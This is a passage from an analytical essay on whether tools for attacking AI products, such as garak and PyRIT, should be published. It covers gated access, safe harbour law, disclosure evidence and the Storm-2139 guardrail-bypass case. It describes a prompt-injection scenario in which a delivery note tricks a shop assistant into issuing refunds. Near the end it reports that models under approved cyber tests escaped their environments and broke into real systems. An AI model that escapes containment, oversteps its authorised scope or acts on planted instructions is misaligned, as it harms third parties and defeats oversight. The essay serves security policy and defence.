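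One compromise is to publish the method but not the working inputs. Happe and Cito report that Fang and others did this with language models that break into websites, describing their approach in general terms and withholding the details needed to repeat it. This is sensible if the missing details are hard to supply. But if Fussell is right, a language model can increasingly supply them, and withholding them then mainly stops other researchers from checking the result.

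Another option is to notify the vendor before publishing. For an attack on a single product, this works as it does for ordinary software. If the attack transfers between models, the researcher may have to tell several model companies and perhaps thousands of businesses that rent their models. She can't keep the attack secret among that many people, so in practice she would tell only the model companies, and the businesses would hear about it later.

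Bejtlich thinks asking researchers to keep their tools private is pointless. He asks them to release each new tool with ways to detect and counter it, such as Courtney for SATAN. For an AI attack, the detection method might be a rule that raises an alarm when the assistant reads a delivery note and then calls the refund tool.

Elastic's *Why we release our security research* combines several of these ideas. Researchers at Endgame, a company that later joined Elastic, wrote it in February 2019. They set out four principles:

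- Before a release, invite a debate that includes people with no stake in it.
- Notify affected parties early and give them generous time.
- Expect the public to object, and treat its objections as a check.
- Give other researchers the benefit of the doubt about their decisions to release or withhold.

The last is good manners more than a safeguard, and a reckless researcher could hide behind it.

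Endgame had applied the approach to a tool for attacking AI. Its "malware gym" trained a program to alter malicious files until a machine-learning malware detector classified them as safe. The researchers released the tool with the best defence they knew. They also built it around a detector that resembled commercial products without copying any of them, so criminals would have had to do considerable work to use it against a real one. But they accepted that some AI harms can't be patched, because convincing fake text and images exploit human perception and there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet.

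### Gated access

Developers can also give a tool only to vetted users, or release it in stages, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* recounts that in February 2019 the company held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The Endgame researchers, responding to that decision, thought that governments could rebuild GPT-2 anyway, but that this was no reason to give it to every amateur.

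OpenAI's newer limits apply to attack capabilities. In September 2026, the company said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Restricting AI attack scanners would raise some of the same problems, such as deciding whom to trust and what to do about small firms that nobody has vetted.

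The comparison is limited because Astra's cyber features attack ordinary software, whose makers can usually patch it, while a scanner attacks models that may have no patch. OpenAI also runs Astra on its own computers, so it can watch what testers do and cut off anyone who abuses it, whereas Garak runs on its users' machines and its developers can't take back a copy. If Cobalt Strike is any guide, vetting buyers of a downloadable program slows piracy at best. A company could run a scanner as an online service and vet its customers, but they could still copy the attacks from the logs of the products it tested. Restricting access therefore works better for a model that few people could rebuild than for an attack message short enough to email.

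### How little research there is

Happe and Cito write that they know of no academic research on the ethics of open-source penetration testing tools, though they mention a survey in which security practitioners agreed that such tools bring both benefits and harms. That is little research for software that people have shared for three decades, and the shortage helps explain why both sides in 2019 relied so much on comparisons with guns.

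Their own study covers 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to attack ordinary computer systems. These prototypes have different targets from scanners, but the researchers faced the same decision about release. Ten of the papers came with full code, three with example prompts only, and three with neither. Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some discussion of ethics, and the most common argument for publication was that defenders must prepare. Only three papers recommended ways to detect or repair what their tools did, and only one mentioned an ethics board.

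Some of the reasoning was also convenient for the researchers. One paper reported complete success in five of ten simulated networks in its results section, but stressed in its ethics section that the tool had only a few exploits and so could do limited harm. Happe and Cito ask researchers to make the two sections consistent. They lean towards releasing general tools and reporting specific flaws privately. They are not neutral, since Happe co-wrote three of the 16 papers, all of which released their code.

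### Permission and the law

A published tool is useful to honest testers only if they are allowed to use it, which according to garak's developers requires the owner's permission. A shop that builds its assistant on a supplier's model can permit an attack on the assistant, but it can't waive the supplier's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of most leading AI companies prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, whatever the tester's motives. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

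Testers also risk a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law covers hostile prompts. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's experiments with the model amounted to hacking. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy is easier to withdraw than a law and doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

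Other laws concern the tools themselves. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* notes that the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw making and distributing programs designed "primarily" for computer crimes. Germany and Britain have such laws. A scanner written for testers should fall outside that definition, but its developers have to rely on a court to agree about its purpose.

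Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. Testers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

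Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so the label alone wouldn't protect a criminal. That answer doesn't work for account suspensions, because a company has to decide while the hostile messages are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. This is still gated access, but an outside body decides who gets it. They admit that a company could still choose only friendly partners. A company also can't promise researchers protection from criminal charges.

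Some companies already had a safe harbour, but it usually covered only traditional security flaws, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after it saw a draft of the proposal. These policies date from early 2024 and may have changed. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued to American policymakers that Congress had encouraged protection for security research, but that AI safety research had nothing similar.

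*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. The shared system would help with attacks that transfer between models, because the shop would no longer depend on its supplier to tell it about them.

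In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's earlier safe harbour for security research. If the shop adopted such a text for its own assistant, an outsider who tested the refund tool in good faith would have the shop's written permission. The model's supplier could still close the outsider's account if it had not made a similar promise.

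## Evidence on whether public attack tools help attackers or defenders more

A public attack tool helps both attackers and defenders, so the dispute is about which side gains more. In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, two governance researchers at Oxford, set out a way to compare the gains.

### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a method does little extra harm if attackers would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other. Researchers often add that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because everyone in a field could use it, and suggest that a researcher instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

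Published attack methods most help attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it. A working program extends the zone to less skilled people. For example, garak might be very useful to a customer who can follow installation instructions but couldn't write a prompt injection, while an expert thief doesn't need it to attack the online shop's assistant.

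How much defenders benefit depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether anyone can fix it, and how fast the fix spreads. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, and many programs install patches automatically. Flaws in locks are harder and slower to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

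Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that misused AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That reason does not apply to an attack scanner, which exploits weaknesses in a product. The conditions are still relevant, but they have to be reassessed for each kind of target.

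A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run a copy. The answers in the table are inferences from the framework.

| Question | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Application built on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the method anyway? | Often, if a person could think of it and type it | Often, and they can practise unseen | Often, for simple attacks |
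| Can defenders act on it? | Partly, with filters and retraining | Partly, in the next version | Yes, by limiting what the model's tools can do |
| How fast does a fix spread? | To all customers at once | As fast as people replace their copies | One owner at a time |

Publishing attack tools seems to help defenders most when the model is hosted, because one company can change the product for everybody, although the company may stop only the attacks it knows about. The effect is harder to judge for open-weight models. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people can retrain such models for harmful purposes as well as protective ones. Someone who can retrain his own copy to stop refusing doesn't need a jailbreak, so a published one helps him little. A tool like Broken Hill helps him more if the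 attacks it computes on an open model also work on a hosted one.

The shop's assistant is a mixed case because a check on who owns an order would be an excellent fix, but every shop has to add its own. A shop that follows security news can add this check within days of a tool's release, while one that has never heard of prompt injection faces more attackers without gaining any protection.

### Who uses offensive tools

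Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, wrote in *VB2020* (2020) that very little evidence supported either side of the argument about offensive tools that had flared up in 2019. To gather some, he compiled public attack libraries into machine code, extracted patterns and searched for them in malicious programs that investigators had already linked to particular groups. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' reports.

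Groups at every level of skill used public attack tools. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove incriminating text. More capable criminals adapted the code to their own programs. Litvak explained that criminals have a strong motive to borrow code because they have less money than government groups, which fits the idea of a Goldilocks zone.

Turla, a sophisticated group, had for two years begun its intrusions with the public Metasploit framework, which the zone does not explain. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have used. As Bejtlich had argued, publishing tools can therefore help even attackers who could build their own, by hiding who they are.

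Defenders also benefited, because borrowed code is hard to disguise. Litvak used it to write detection rules, and in June 2020 Intezer searched for one public library and found programs belonging to the Lazarus group that had gone almost undetected.

The map shows that attackers use public tools, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. It also covers only groups that somebody had caught and identified. Litvak doubted that remote-control tools do much good, because they give an intruder so much of what he needs, but he said that hard data on the benefits was missing. Later examples also don't show what would have happened without the tools. Hilt and Zahravi's *From Defense to Offense* reports that the hacking group APT41 used a red-team tool to communicate with infected computers through Google Sheets and Google Drive. APT41 might have failed without the tool, or it might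 have written its own in a week.

### Disclosure and the spread of attacks

To learn what effect publication has, researchers need to compare cases with and without it. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared software flaws that their discoverers made public immediately with flaws that were first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to a course summary by Bhattacharya, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers combined them with details of each flaw from a national database. They modelled how attacks spread, when each firm was first attacked and how many attacks there were.

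After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. The effect was stronger in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers choose times when defenders are busy. But attacks also ended sooner, as well as starting sooner, and their total number was about the same.

In LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra warn that this doesn't necessarily favour private reporting. They think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier, which would be a benefit of disclosure.

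Even when the number of attacks is the same, the harm may still differ. Suppose thieves attack 10 shops a month for a year if a method stays private, and 40 a month for three months if it becomes public. Both come to 120 attacks, but in the public case more of them hit shops that have had no time to prepare. Alerts record attempts, so they can't show how many succeeded. Ransbotham and Mitra add that poorer or less sophisticated people may suffer more of the harm, which is also the worry about small shops.

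The study's comparison is better evidence about cause than a map of users is, but the people who found each flaw chose how to disclose it. If they disclosed the more dangerous flaws publicly, attacks on those flaws might have spread faster however they were disclosed. Adjusting for the details in a database reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The study also covers only information about flaws, and a program that exploits them might have a larger effect.

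### Exploitation after the release of exploit code

The Cyentia Institute, a research company, has studied the release of exploit code in a series of reports for Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities. *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021), part of that series, covers 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It combines data on scans and repairs at nearly 500 organisations with attacks recorded by security devices.

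Exploit code was public for 6.5 per cent of the flaws, 3.7 per cent showed signs of real attacks, and 1.3 per cent had both. Attackers therefore targeted about 20 per cent of the flaws with public code (1.3 / 6.5) and about 2.6 per cent of the others (2.4 / 93.5), a ratio of nearly eight. The first volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* had found a ratio of seven in older data.

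The other side can cite the same figures. About two thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code, so attackers often managed without it. But flaws with public code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity as the other attacked flaws, across six times as many organisations.

Publication can't fully explain these ratios. People write exploit code for flaws that are easy to use and affect popular programs, and criminals prefer the same flaws. Published code may also help security companies recognise attacks, so their devices may count more of them. Some of the activity could come from authorised testers running the public code. The first volume reports a five-fold jump in detections when exploit code comes out, which is more useful because the software's popularity can't easily explain the timing. But researchers may publish code just when a flaw is attracting attention for other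 reasons.

In the best-known finding, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch than when it appeared afterwards. The previous volume had put the difference at 47 days. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* gives the sample for that analysis as 473 flaws disclosed in 2019. The Cyentia analysts warn readers not to dwell on the exact number, because it grows with the length of the period studied.

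The analysts tested two explanations that would favour early release. They checked whether early code makes organisations repair flaws sooner, and found that repairs took an average of 63 days when the code came before the patch and 53 when the patch came first. They also checked whether early code merely lets defenders notice attacks sooner, by helping security companies write detection rules, and found that those rules tended to arrive more slowly when the code came first. They concluded that early release helps attackers, and claimed to have ruled out every other explanation.

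That claim is too strong, partly because the analysts measured the timing of attacks from the release of the patch. Suppose attacks on a flaw begin 60 days after it becomes known, whether or not anyone publishes attack code. The attacks would then start 30 days after a patch released on day 30, but 60 days before one released on day 120. A late patch also gives people more time to publish code first, so slow vendors could account for part of the 98 days even if the code had no effect. Slow vendors may also help explain the slower repairs, since the analysts timed those from publication of the flaw, and few organisations can repair a program before its vendor has written a patch.

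Still, Mitra and Ransbotham found faster attacks in different data, using a different comparison. There is fairly good reason to believe that publishing the means to exploit a particular flaw leads to earlier attacks, but much less reason to believe that it raises the total harm by anything like 15 times.

For AI, the closest equivalent to exploit code is a new, working attack on a named model whose developer has had no chance to respond. The software evidence supports delaying publication of such an attack. It is much less relevant to a scanner full of famous jailbreaks that developers have known about for years.

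Kenna's data also supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point about how fast fixes spread. Organisations repaired half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to repair half of those in Linux and SAP software. The analysts partly credit Google's and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates. A hosted model resembles the fast group, but thousands of shops that must each repair their own refund tool could easily resemble the slow one. The analysts want researchers to leave time between the patch and the release of exploit code. For an AI attack, that pause should be long enough for the shops, as well as the model's developer, to make their fixes.

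### The missing evidence on AI tools

There seems to be no published case of criminals using garak or PyRIT to attack an AI product, or of a company fixing a flaw because one of these tools was public. Microsoft's own use of PyRIT and Zenity's findings in Copilot don't show that releasing the tools helps defenders, because both could have happened with private tools.

The absence of criminal cases is weak evidence that criminals don't use the tools. A shop whose assistant was attacked would see the messages but might not know which program sent them, and it might not keep them for long. Few companies would publish such messages.

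Published investigations show attackers managing with simpler methods. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to attract intruders, recorded over 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* (2026). In one campaign, attackers sent about 80,000 requests in search of badly configured servers that would give them access to commercial language models. Three harmless messages made up about 78,000 of those requests, based on counts in Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). The most common was "hi". A reply to any of them shows that a model is there and may help to identify it. GreyNoise argues in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* that attackers wouldn't map so many systems unless they planned to use the results.

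The operators of the other campaign used an ordinary public testing service to exploit a flaw that makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. Testers use such services to learn whether a target has contacted an address they control. Decoys cannot show whether the people behind a campaign are criminals or overeager researchers.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs that malicious users of AI left behind. Most used simple false claims to get models to help them, and the investigators saw no sophisticated disguises. When a model refused one user, he or she switched to an uncensored version, which did the work. By Shevlane and Dafoe's first condition, publishing a library of jailbreaks would have added little to what these people could already do. But they were careless enough to leave logs, so more skilled attackers may work differently. The users in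 the logs also wanted help attacking other people, which is a different problem from making a shop's AI assistant pay a refund.

Attackers are interested in public security material for AI. Google saw some attackers experiment with a public plug-in that gives an AI coding tool knowledge from over 85,000 old vulnerability reports. The plug-in helps a model look for flaws in other software, so it isn't an attack scanner like garak, and experimenting with it doesn't mean the attackers broke into anything. Still, the case makes it plausible that criminals have at least looked at garak.

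Researchers could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. Garak's fixed prompts are public, so a researcher could set up decoy AI shop assistants and count how often those prompts arrive before and after each new release. A jump after a release would suggest that strangers were using the new probes, although some of them would be honest testers who had targeted a decoy by mistake. To measure the benefit to defenders, model companies could record which tool led to each report they receive and how long the fix took. Adaptive attacks would be harder to trace because their wording changes.

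### Storm-2139

The clearest legal case against makers of tools for attacking AI products concerns a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, and the account of what the group did comes from Microsoft. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia, according to Information Security Buzz, and in 2025 it amended the complaint to name four alleged members.

Members of Storm-2139 collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources, according to Microsoft's lawyer in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*. They used the credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, altered what the services could do, and then resold the access. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* adds that they supplied instructions for making illicit material, including nonconsensual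 sexual images, often of celebrities.

The tools appear to have been purpose-built. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls them "malicious tools designed to bypass the guardrails" of AI services, and the published accounts do not connect them with garak, PyRIT or any other public test tool, so the case is not evidence that publishing scanners helps criminals. Keeping garak private would probably not have stopped people who could write their own tools.

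The case does show how a few skilled people can equip many others. Creators developed the tools, providers distributed them and users made the images. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the attackers had the method without publication and shared it among themselves. A public scanner such as Garak would not have done the same job, because the group got in with stolen credentials, and Garak doesn't steal credentials or resell access. A supporter of restrictions could fairly argue that free tools are easier to get, since these users had to find a seller but could have downloaded a free tool in minutes. Still, ordinary measures such as keeping login keys out of public files would have helped customers more than restricting scanners.

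### Authorised tests that leave their scope

Attack tools can also do unintended harm. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models being tested on their ability to attack computer systems had reached real organisations. OpenAI had a similar incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Cisco Talos, the models were in an approved test with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, and they escaped from the test environment, combined several real vulnerabilities and broke into working systems to reach their objective.

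These were tests of models attacking ordinary software, so they are not examples of AI attack scanners going wrong. They are relevant to scanners that act as autonomous agents, which also have a goal, a choice of methods, the ability to run code and perhaps a network connection. Suppose the shop tells an agent to obtain a refund on a stranger's order by planting text in a delivery note. The tester expects it to edit a dummy note. If the agent can reach the internet, it may find that it can change a real note by breaking into the website of the courier, which, unlike the shop, did not give permission for the test.

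A scanner that only sends fixed prompts sends them to the address in its configuration file and never chooses a new target. It can still cause trouble if the tester types the wrong address or a prompt causes the assistant to use a live tool, so even this kind of scan needs a staging copy.

Adaptive scanners fall in between. PyRIT's attacking model writes new messages, but if the surrounding program sends them only to the shop's assistant, even a clever message won't go anywhere else. The risk rises when the attacking model can also write and run programs, as in the agent-run tests that Dreadnode describes. Telling such an agent to stay within scope is not enough, for much the same reason that the NCSC advises against relying on a model to enforce its own limits. The tester should block every address except the target's at the network level and give the agent no working credentials for anything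 else. She should also watch the traffic during the test, because an agent that gets round the block may do a lot of damage before anyone reads the final report.

This changes the case for publication a little. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could also cover unintended harm, with negligent users in place of attackers. Publishing an autonomous scanner would make it available to many people who have never secured a test environment, including the staff of small shops. Safeguards inside the tool can help these users because an honest tester has every reason to leave on a setting that confines the scanner to one address, whereas a criminal will delete it. Developers who publish such agents should therefore make confinement the default and require the user to list each permitted address before the first attack.
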